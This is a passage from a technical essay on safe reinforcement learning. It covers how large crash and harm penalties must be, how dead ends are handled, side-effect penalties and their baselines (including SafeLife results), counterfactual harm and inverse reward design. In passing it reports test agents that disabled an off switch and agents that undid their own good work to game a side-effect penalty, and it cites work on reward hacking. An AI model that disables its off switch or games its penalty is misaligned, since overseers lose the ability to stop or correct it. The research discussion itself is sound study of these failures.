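The claim that a higher reward makes the policy unsafe is false as stated. If the distances in the chain are reversed, so that the goal is one move from the start and the unsafe state is two, the diameter is still 2 and the controllability still 1, so the formula again gives −2. With a reward of −1.5 for entering the unsafe state, which is above −2, going to the goal returns −1 and going to the unsafe state returns −2.5, so the optimal policy is safe. This holds for any task reward between −1 and 0, because the route to the unsafe state returns at most −1.5 and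 the route to the goal at least −1.

For the road, the formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but much larger than necessary. The diameter, or longest expected trip, is just under 20 steps. The smallest difference in safety between two policies is about 0.00089, for two policies that differ only on the first segment and drive fast on the rest. The formula therefore gives a penalty of about 22,400, although 1,130 is enough for the actual reward of −1 per step. Part of the gap arises because the formula covers every possible task reward. The worst one in the range gives −1 for each slow step and 0 for each fast step, and it requires a penalty of about 2,240. The remaining factor of ten arises because the diameter counts all the steps of the trip, whereas each choice of speed affects the reward from only two steps.

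Later versions of the work omit the claim of exactness. In a 2024 poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and show that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### Learning the penalty

Controllability and diameter are hard to compute for a large problem, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb for learners. The learner tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated. Its reward for entering an unsafe state is the lowest estimate minus the highest, or the lowest task reward if that is lower. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present this rule as the main method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, and stress that it works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

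The first test of the rule used a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal gave +1, each step gave −0.1, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaced the one the agent chose. The agent learned for 10,000 episodes per run, and the results were averaged over 70 runs. Among fixed lava rewards between −5 and 0, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. As the chance of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties. It also fell into the lava more often, because it started right next to it.

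A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, adding the learned penalty to a standard algorithm greatly reduced the failure rate. Two methods that instead limited expected harm still failed often, even with the limit set to zero. The safer robot earned less reward, partly because the task also rewarded every movement towards the goal. In another task with a single large obstacle, random disturbances made little difference to its failure rate.

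The rule leaves out controllability, in effect treating it as 1, which can make the penalty far too small. In the road example, if a crash has no reward of its own, the lowest state value is about −20, for a slow trip from the start, and the highest is 0, so the learned penalty is about 20. Crashes are too rare to lower the values much further, so the penalty stays at less than a fiftieth of the size needed to make slow driving worthwhile. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow each time a learner enters an unsafe state by accident. That works in the lava grid, where some states lead to harm with high probability and so acquire very low values, but it works poorly where the danger is a small probability spread over many steps, as on most roads.

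### Dead ends that no policy can avoid

Even the slowest policy on the road crashes in 100 of every 100,000 trips. A crash is a dead end, a state from which the vehicle can't reach its goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Kolobov, Mausam and Weld distinguish dead ends with a finite penalty from those with an infinite penalty. For example, someone who misses a concert after taking a cheap connecting flight loses at most the price of the ticket, whereas climbers on Everest may regard their lives as infinitely valuable.

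The obvious way to give dead ends a finite cost is to impose a penalty D for entering one and end the run. Kolobov and colleagues point out that this can make a state count as worse than a dead end even though the goal can still be reached from it. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1), and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than the penalty D for a dead end.

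The claim that a larger D can't solve this is true only if the cost of the action rises with D. With ε = 0.01 and D = 100, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01, which is more than a dead end. If the designer raises D to 200 and the action still costs 1.01, the state costs 199.01, which is less than a dead end. However, for any D, someone can construct a problem where the oddity occurs.

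Their solution is to cap the cost of every state at D. When the expected cost of carrying on reaches D, the agent gives up. This is equivalent to adding a "give up" action with cost D to every state, so ordinary value iteration can solve the problem. The cap makes sense for a concert, because a traveller can decide to stay at home at any moment. It makes less sense for a crash, because a vehicle skidding towards a wall can't stop by accepting a fixed cost. A driving model should include the action only in states where giving up is physically possible, such as when the car can turn round in the blocked lane.

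Expected cost stops being useful when dead ends carry an infinite penalty, which is the natural choice if no finite penalty is large enough. Every policy on the road has some chance of a crash, so all 1,024 policies have an infinite expected cost. A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore cannot rank a policy with 100 crashes per 100,000 trips above one with 996.

Kolobov and colleagues therefore put success first. The best policy is the one with the highest probability of reaching the goal, and cost only decides between policies with equal probabilities. Their algorithm works in two stages:

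1. It computes P(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that doesn't achieve it.
2. It minimises expected cost with the actions that remain, counting only runs that reach the goal. To do so, it multiplies the probability of each transition from s to s′ by P(s′)/P(s), which gives the probability of that transition among successful runs.

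On the road, the first stage rules out fast driving everywhere, which leaves no choice for the second, and the trip takes 20 steps. Time affects the choice only when two policies have exactly the same probability of success, which is rare when each action has its own small risk.

### A threshold for dead ends

Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies as putting success first. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest difference in success probability between the safest policies and the others. Once the penalty D times that difference exceeds any possible saving in cost, no riskier policy can be optimal. In the road example, the threshold is again 1,130.

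A penalty below the threshold may do little to ensure safety. In one example, an action that costs 1 leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may choose the action that fails half the time.

The argument assumes a smallest difference in risk. Suppose instead that a vehicle can choose any speed v, takes 1/v steps to cross a segment, and crashes with probability kv², where k is a constant. If we ignore the rest of the road, the best speed is 1/(2Ck)^(1/3). Doubling the penalty C lowers this speed by about 21%, but no finite penalty produces the safest possible speed, because the vehicle could always go a little slower, so the designer has to decide how much safety is enough.

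Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but say that a good value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. They tested D = 500 on 21 planning-competition problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. On every problem, the planner found a policy that was also optimal under the success-first rule, and it ran at least ten times faster than their success-first algorithm. But the same guess would fail in a factory example by Trevizan and co-authors (2017), where the planner picks the riskier option unless D is above 7,700.

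### When the penalty is too large

If the threshold is unknown, the simplest precaution is an enormous penalty. This may add little computing time for an exact planner. When Kolobov and colleagues raised D from 500 to 500 million, solution times grew by a factor of at most 1.5. The increase was small partly because their planner could recognise most dead ends immediately. With this feature switched off, the planner had to raise its estimate of the penalty at a dead end gradually until the estimate reached D, and solution times grew by orders of magnitude.

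Very large numbers can also cause small ones to be lost in rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near 500 million are 32 apart, so a planner that uses it can't represent a one-step difference between two states with values near −500 million.

The behaviour that a large penalty produces may be a bigger problem. Suppose the vehicle can cancel the trip before setting off, for a reward of −200. Slow driving takes about 20 steps and has a crash probability of 0.001, so the planner cancels once C exceeds about 180,000. If every crash caused one minor injury, a penalty set at the monetary price of about 113,000 would still let the vehicle drive. But a cancelled trip never ends in a crash, so cancelling is the only safe policy by the definition in *ROSARL*, and any penalty large enough to guarantee safety in that sense makes the planner cancel. Whether this is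 excessive depends on the harm. If every crash killed someone, a penalty set at the price of nearly 38 million would also make the planner cancel, and most people would probably agree with that choice.

If cancelling is impossible, a huge penalty can still cause long delays for tiny improvements in safety. Suppose the vehicle can also crawl, taking 100 steps per segment with a crash probability of 0.00009. Crawling takes 98 more steps per segment than slow driving and lowers the crash probability by 0.00001, so it becomes worthwhile when C exceeds about 9.8 million. The trip then takes 1,000 steps instead of 20, and crashes fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 trips.

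An excessive penalty also makes learning harder. In the lava grid, the agent moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. With a reward of −5 for lava, a single accidental slip could lower an action's estimated value by 0.5, as much as the penalty for five ordinary steps, and the agent then needed many better results to correct it. Ni and colleagues also warn that very large penalties cause numerical instability and worse performance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for breaking a constraint and reported the highest return at 0.1. Above 1, the learner didn't settle on a policy at all. These values are of little use for choosing penalties in other tasks.

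### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step that ended outside the permitted area, using the same two tasks for both. In one, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a drone had to fly a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. In both tasks, following the path exactly meant leaving the permitted area. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each penalty and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes.

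| Task | Penalty per step | Episodes without a violation | Typical tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m sideways |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m sideways |
| Drone | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

A penalty of 1 failed because the vehicle lost more reward by staying in its lane than by leaving it. The vehicle loses 50 × (e/1.8)² per step for a sideways error of e metres. When the path is 2.5 metres from the centre, a vehicle at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 per step, while leaving the lane to follow the path incurs a penalty of only 1. By this rough estimate, a penalty of about 10 would have made it worthwhile to stay in the lane, so 1,000 was about a hundred times what the task needed.

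The large penalty made the vehicle safe but overcautious. A vehicle that followed the path exactly, but stayed at the edge of its lane whenever the path went outside it, would have a sideways error of about 0.35 metres, a third of the error with the large penalty. Yun and colleagues' own method adjusts each action so that a separate backup policy can always bring the vehicle back to a safe state. It reduced the error to 0.53 metres without any violations. They tried no penalties between 1 and 1,000, however, so their comparison doesn't show how well the best penalty would perform.

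In the drone task, the tracking error was only slightly larger with the large penalty, and the uncertainty ranges of the two errors overlap. But the drone still rose above the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. A large enough penalty guarantees that the optimal policy is safe, but a learner only approximates that policy. Yun and colleagues use the known equations of motion of both machines to enforce safety at every step, which a penalty can't do.

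### Different degrees of harm

A penalty chosen only to be large enough also doesn't reflect how serious each harm is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. If both carry the same penalty, the planner minimises the total probability of either. It would therefore choose a 0.9% chance of hitting the baby over a 1% chance of breaking the vase.

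They suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a smaller weight for lesser harms. This restores the ranking, but a penalty with a weight below 1 may be too small to guarantee that the planner avoids the harm where it can. The designer could instead keep the penalty for breaking the vase at the guaranteed level and raise the penalty for harming the baby. With a penalty of 22,400 for the vase and a hundred times that for the baby, the planner accepts up to a 1% risk to the baby to avoid certainly breaking the vase. The ratio between the two penalties again sets a trade-off, which no bound on sufficient penalties can determine.

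## Deciding which states count as harmful

A penalty of the right size won't prevent harm if the designer attaches it to the wrong states. Suppose the last segment of the road has a puddle beside a busy pavement, and driving through it fast soaks pedestrians. The designer has penalized delay and crashes, but not splashing. With C = 1,000, driving that segment fast has an expected reward of −2 and driving it slowly −2.1, so the planner drives fast. A splash penalty of just over 0.1 would have made it drive slowly.

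With C = 1,200, the vehicle drives slowly everywhere and nobody gets wet, but only by coincidence. If better brakes halve the crash probability of fast driving to 0.0005, slow driving is worthwhile only when C exceeds about 2,500, so the vehicle speeds up and starts soaking people even though the reward hasn't changed.

The example of the splashing car comes from a survey of such cases, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020). The survey also describes the opposite mistake of penalizing too many states. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and wouldn't move. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on.

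### Four ways to miss a harm

Sometimes the designer doesn't think of the harm. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only after the product had reached Asia, so more testing in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would not have revealed it. Oregon State University's public collection of incidents, *Negative Side Effects*, records the setting, place and date of each one so that designers can learn from harms that others overlooked.

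In other cases the designer knows about the harm, but the state description omits it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model includes everything that affects the time taken, but not the rug that the box dirties. On the road, "last segment, driving fast" is likewise one state whether or not anyone is on the pavement, so the designer can only give it an average penalty. If people are there on one trip in twenty, a splash penalty of 1 averages 0.05, which is too small to slow the vehicle on any trip, even when the pavement is full. Raising the penalty to 4 makes the average 0.2, which slows the vehicle on every trip, including those when the pavement is empty.

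Sensors can also fail to detect a harm that the state description includes. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. Its designers could have added a state for this harm with an enormous penalty, but the robot would still have needed a sensor that could tell faeces from ordinary dirt. More seriously, a self-driving car may fail to detect a construction worker's hand signals.

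Finally, one label may cover harms of very different severity. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen driving papers that use one fixed penalty for every collision, so a slow bump counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The designer can split the state by speed or by victim if the vehicle can tell the cases apart.

Each of these failures needs its own fix. A better camera helps only if the state has a variable for what it records and the reward depends on that variable. The model's predictions can also be incomplete. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as a change in the real world that the goal didn't prescribe, and points out that an inaccurate model may not predict it.

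### Omission as indifference

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They argue that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The planner will then cause major damage for even a tiny gain in the task, such as the gain of a tenth of a step from soaking the pedestrians on the last road segment.

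A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible harm may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a general penalty for changing the environment. They expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might work for the other.

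This argument is more convincing for a living room than for a road. Nobody chose to put a puddle or a fallen branch on the road, and a vehicle that clears the branch from its lane makes the road better for everyone.

### Penalising change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build a general penalty from a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. The baseline s′ is a state of the world to compare against. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the current state s and the baseline, and the weight β sets the price of that distance. On each step the agent receives

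r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the ordinary task reward.

The weight β has to be high enough to prevent side effects but low enough to allow damage that the task requires. Suppose breaking a vase has a deviation of 0.5, and walking around it takes two extra steps, each with a reward of −1. A robot that is penalized once for the deviation will walk around the vase if β is above 4. If breaking eggs has the same deviation and making an omelette has a reward of 50, the robot will make the omelette as long as β is below 100. An absolute ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the robot from making the omelette.

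A simple deviation measure counts how many features of the world differ from the baseline. The result depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan may count as a constant feature or a constantly changing one. Another measure checks whether the agent can return to the baseline. This measure doesn't depend on how many features differ, but an agent that has broken one vase can never return, so it receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

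Relative reachability avoids this by counting lost options. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of ever reaching state y from state x. (In a discounted version, the value also falls with the number of steps.) The deviation is the average, over all states y, of

max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

Ignoring the robot's position, a room with three vases has eight possible arrangements of broken and intact vases. All eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking the second raises it to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. More damage means a larger penalty, but the third vase adds only a quarter as much as the first, and a cheap vase counts as much as an heirloom. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback.

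Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachability with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In the version given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the designer picks n auxiliary reward functions that need have nothing to do with the task. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. The reasoning is that a robot that wrecks a factory's conveyor belt becomes worse at almost anything its owners might later want, so preserving its performance on arbitrary goals should also preserve its performance on the goal they forgot to specify.

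Both measures work best for lasting damage that limits what the agent can do later. Soaked pedestrians dry off, and splashing them doesn't limit where the vehicle can drive. Relative reachability without discounting therefore gives the splash a deviation of zero, and the splash would not affect most auxiliary goals.

Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every state with every other. The aircraft model of Kochenderfer and colleagues has up to 10 million states, which would mean comparing up to 100 trillion pairs.

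### How the baseline goes wrong

| Baseline | The agent's effects are measured against | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the run began | The agent prevents changes that it didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing on the latest step | Damage is free, or action is costly, where doing nothing is dangerous |

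Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can never be reached again. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale from 0 (always interferes) to 1 (never interferes), while an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8.

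In another test, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase deviates from the inaction baseline. Several versions of the penalty made the agent lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

Stepwise inaction avoids both failures because it compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. It needs a correction for delayed effects, since putting a vase on the belt changes little at first. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline, assuming the agent takes no further action, and compare the two results.

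Driving shows the weakness of this baseline. On a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent can spill the coffee itself without a penalty. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) fear a worse outcome, that the agent will take its hands off the wheel because that is the least disruptive action. The deviation measure determines whether it would do so. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, so steering away from a crash incurs no penalty, but AUP also penalises gains and therefore penalises the steering.

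In a test with an off switch, agents using the inaction baseline disabled the switch when their penalty covered only losses, but left it alone when the penalty covered gains too. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can discourage improvements that people want.

For a vehicle, a sensible default would be to slow down and stay in the lane. Amodei and colleagues similarly propose comparing the agent with a policy already known to be safe, because a robot carrying a heavy box could cause harm by suddenly stopping. But someone has to design this default for each task, which requires the same knowledge of dangers that the general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

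The choice of deviation measure mattered in a test adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box irretrievably into a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline scored 0, because both routes make that impossible. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. However, tuning contributed to these high scores. For each penalty and grid world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best by the designer's true preferences. A designer who could measure those preferences could have used them as the reward instead.

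### The SafeLife penalty sweep

SafeLife tests for side effects in a larger world. Wainwright and Eckersley based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates on a blue square and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells.

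To measure damage, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and do the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted. They then calculate how far cells of each colour would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. The agent is never given this score. During training, it instead receives a penalty λ for every cell that differs from that cell's starting state, except for the agent's goals and the cell the agent occupies. Each trained agent played 100 levels ten times.

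| λ | Creation: task done | Creation: green damage | Removal: task done | Removal: green damage | Removal with spawners: task done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
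| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In the worlds without spawners, λ = 1 is a fair compromise. In the creation task, it reduced damage by 40% and the work done by about 13%. Higher penalties made the agents so passive that many never finished a level. The standard deviations across levels were roughly 0.1 to 0.25, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

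The spawner columns show the sushi problem on a larger scale. Yellow damage of about 0.1 is random variation, and an agent with no penalty stays at that level. At λ = 0.5 it rises to 0.91, because every new yellow cell counts as a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroys them. In another task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing green damage.

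Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a separate penalty sweep on levels with spawners. It scores agents as 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects. In the creation task, every agent scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. In the removal task, the penalty weight λ made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, the agents did much less work, but damage fell only at still higher penalties, so agents with intermediate penalties were neither useful nor safe.

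Turner and colleagues did better by changing the baseline and the deviation measure. They trained AUP agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward from a small neural network trained to summarise images of the game. On creation levels with spawners, these agents earned 111% as much reward and caused 39% as much damage as agents with no penalty. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state usually earned nothing there. On a removal task without spawners, however, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, much less than the starting-state penalty did. AUP also has the same problem with weights as the other methods, and its agents stopped moving when λ was too large.

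Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the damage to imperfect learning. An exact planner would avoid that problem, but a badly chosen baseline would cause the same trouble for an exact planner as for a learning agent.

### Learning the penalty from people

People can also point out harms after deployment. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the original reward and have the robot learn a separate penalty from feedback. The robot then replans to minimise the penalty without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. This limit is useful because the box robot's owner may accept some dirt on the rug if avoiding it would take ten times as long. It also removes the need to convert minutes into cleaning bills. In their survey, they warn against using this method for safety-critical harms, because it always prioritises the task.

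*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a way for a robot to learn more from each question it asks a person. The robot first assumes that every action is harmless. It groups similar states and asks more about the groups where feedback has most often contradicted its model. It chooses the form of each question based on how informative that form is, how much effort it takes to answer and how likely the person is to answer it. The person may approve or reject an action, correct the robot, demonstrate a safe action or say how bad the damage is. A classifier then extends the answers to states the robot didn't ask about.

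In a simulated city where some damage to grass was unavoidable, the robot's average trip cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored the grass and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties from the start. In most comparisons, the robot caused no more damage than robots that used other methods of asking questions. The experiments used computer-generated answers instead of human ones, and the method assumes that answers are immediate and correct.

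The method still has two limits. First, Anand and Saisubramanian set the penalties at 1 for each move, 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage, so they had already decided that severely damaging a patch of grass was as bad as making ten moves. Feedback only determined which states received which damage penalty. Second, the classifier can use only features that the robot already has. In the vase task, these were whether a vase was present and whether the floor was carpeted, so feedback could not have taught the robot to take special care near a sleeping child.

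If a robot's model can't represent the harm, people can change the robot's surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and cite Amazon covering warehouse skylights to reduce glare for its robots. The owner of the box robot could move the rug, and the city could drain the puddle. Such changes can also remove harms that no policy could have avoided.

### Whether harm belongs to a state

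All these methods assume that someone can identify harm by examining the state of the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, as any reward on final states does. Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect more broadly, by the whole sequence of states and actions that led to it. Counterfactual accounts define harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, which is not part of that sequence.

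Suppose two trips end in the same state, with the vehicle against a fence and its passenger's wrist broken. On the first trip, the road was clear and the vehicle swerved because of a fault. On the second, a lorry had stopped in its path, and the swerve prevented a fatal crash. If an unhurt passenger is worth 0, a broken wrist −100 and a death −10,000, a reward on the final state is −100 for both trips. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, instead measure harm as the amount by which a default action would have turned out better, or zero if it would have turned out worse. If the default is to drive straight on, the swerve did 100 of harm on the first trip and none on the second.

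This difference doesn't affect which action the planner chooses here. The planner already compares swerving with driving on, so it swerves for the lorry but not on a clear road. More generally, subtracting the default outcome's value from every action's value doesn't change any decision, because it shifts every value by the same amount. The counterfactual definition affects choices only because it counts losses and ignores gains.

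Richens and colleagues describe two treatments that have the same survival rate but differ in the harm they do. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. If those deaths fall at random, half of the patients killed would have recovered without treatment, so the second treatment harms 10% of patients, while the first harms no one. A planner whose rewards depend only on whether patients survive is indifferent between the two. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, which makes the first treatment better for any positive λ.

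Adding information to the state fixes the fence case. If the state records whether a lorry was ahead, the designer can penalise only unnecessary swerves. The state can also record whether the vehicle hit a cyclist or arrived after the cyclist was injured. Without that distinction, a penalty for being near an injured person would favour taking another route over stopping to help.

The medical case is harder because no record of events shows whether a patient who died would have recovered untreated. The two treatments are identical in an MDP because patients survive with probability 0.8 under either one. Without treatment, they survive with probability 0.5. Given these probabilities, the share of patients harmed by a treatment could be anywhere from zero, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway, to 20%, if they would all have recovered untreated. Finding the actual share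 requires a causal model of how the disease and the treatment work. Someone with such a model can calculate each treatment's expected harm and attach it to the action as an ordinary reward, so an MDP can use this information even though it doesn't supply it.

The counterfactual definition can give the wrong answer. If the vehicle crushes a parked bicycle a second before a runaway lorry would have done so, the owner is no worse off than they would have been otherwise, yet the vehicle clearly did the damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses such cases with a more elaborate test of whether the action actually caused the bad outcome, and replaces the default action with a default level of wellbeing, below which an outcome can count as harm.

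The choice of default remains contentious under either definition. A vehicle that passes an injured cyclist does no harm if the default is to keep driving, but it does harm if the default is that the cyclist can expect help. Side-effect penalties have the same baseline problem, and it seems hard to solve without deciding what road users owe one another.

Extra weight on harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment cures 85% of patients and kills 15%, half of whom would have recovered. If survival is worth 1, this treatment scores 0.85 − 0.075λ, against 0.80 for the harmless treatment. If λ is above two thirds, the planner chooses the harmless treatment, and five more patients in every hundred die. Some doctors would defend that choice, but a designer should make it deliberately.

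### Treating the written reward as evidence

A planner can also take into account that its designer probably forgot something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on land with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she left out of the reward, and drives into it.

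Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that Alice was likely to write a reward that led to good behaviour where she tested it. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights she intended and M̃ for the test environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w* · φ ] )

Here φ counts how much of each feature, such as grass, the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in M̃, and β represents confidence in Alice's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

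Suppose Alice can write a reward that makes the robot avoid grass, giving a 12-step route, or one that ignores grass, giving a 10-step route over 5 squares of grass. Each step is worth −1. If each square of grass is also worth −1 to her, the routes are worth −12 and −15, and with β = 1 she writes the grass-avoiding reward with probability 0.95. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −12 and −10, and the probability is 0.12. If the robot starts out considering both possibilities equally likely and receives the grass-avoiding reward, it should be 89% confident that she minds grass.

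Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −100, 0 and +100 equally likely. Neither test route crosses lava, so all three weights explain Alice's choice equally well, and their probabilities stay at one third each even though her written reward gives lava a zero.

The three lava weights average 0, so a planner that maximises expected reward still crosses a square of lava to save four steps. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst weights in a sample drawn from the inferred probabilities. The worst lava weight is −100, so the robot goes round the lava.

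A robot that plans for the worst case again needs a baseline against which to measure rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks worst, even though it makes no difference to a planner that maximises expected reward. The average features of the test environment worked best of the baselines that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. With this baseline, the robot in effect falls back on the kind of route it would have taken in that environment.

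The reward was designed on maps with no lava, and the method was then tested on maps with 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. It still mostly avoided the lava when the reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did much worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains first labelled each square, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

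Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, so they expect it will need to ask its designer questions, as Anand and Saisubramanian's robot does. The method assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that the designer's mistakes follow one simple pattern. It must also solve planning problems during inference, which makes it slow for large models.

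Krakovna and colleagues add that inverse reward design relies on the written reward being right for the test environment. If Alice's test roads had puddles and she never thought about splashing, the robot would treat her silence as evidence that she doesn't mind it. With the numbers above, a robot that saw her ignore the grass would be 95% sure that grass was harmless to her. The method therefore protects against harms that were absent during testing, but if a harmful state was present and went unnoticed, it can make the planner more confident that the state is safe.

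Recent work weakens or replaces this reliance on the test environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also treats the written reward as a random approximation of the true one, but assumes that the written reward is independent of the environment where the agent acts, given the true reward. This assumption seems reasonable for a robot sold worldwide, but less so for one that its designer tuned in the building where it will work.

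*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar caution to learners. It defines the gap between the written and the true reward for each state and action, and aims to weaken learning updates where that gap is likely to be large. It measures overall misalignment as the average gap over the states that a policy visits. Adding 5 everywhere to an otherwise perfect reward therefore creates a misalignment of 5, even though this changes no decision in a task that never ends. A robot that stays on familiar ground and never finishes its job can still have a misalignment close to zero.

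## Average outcomes, rare disasters and near misses

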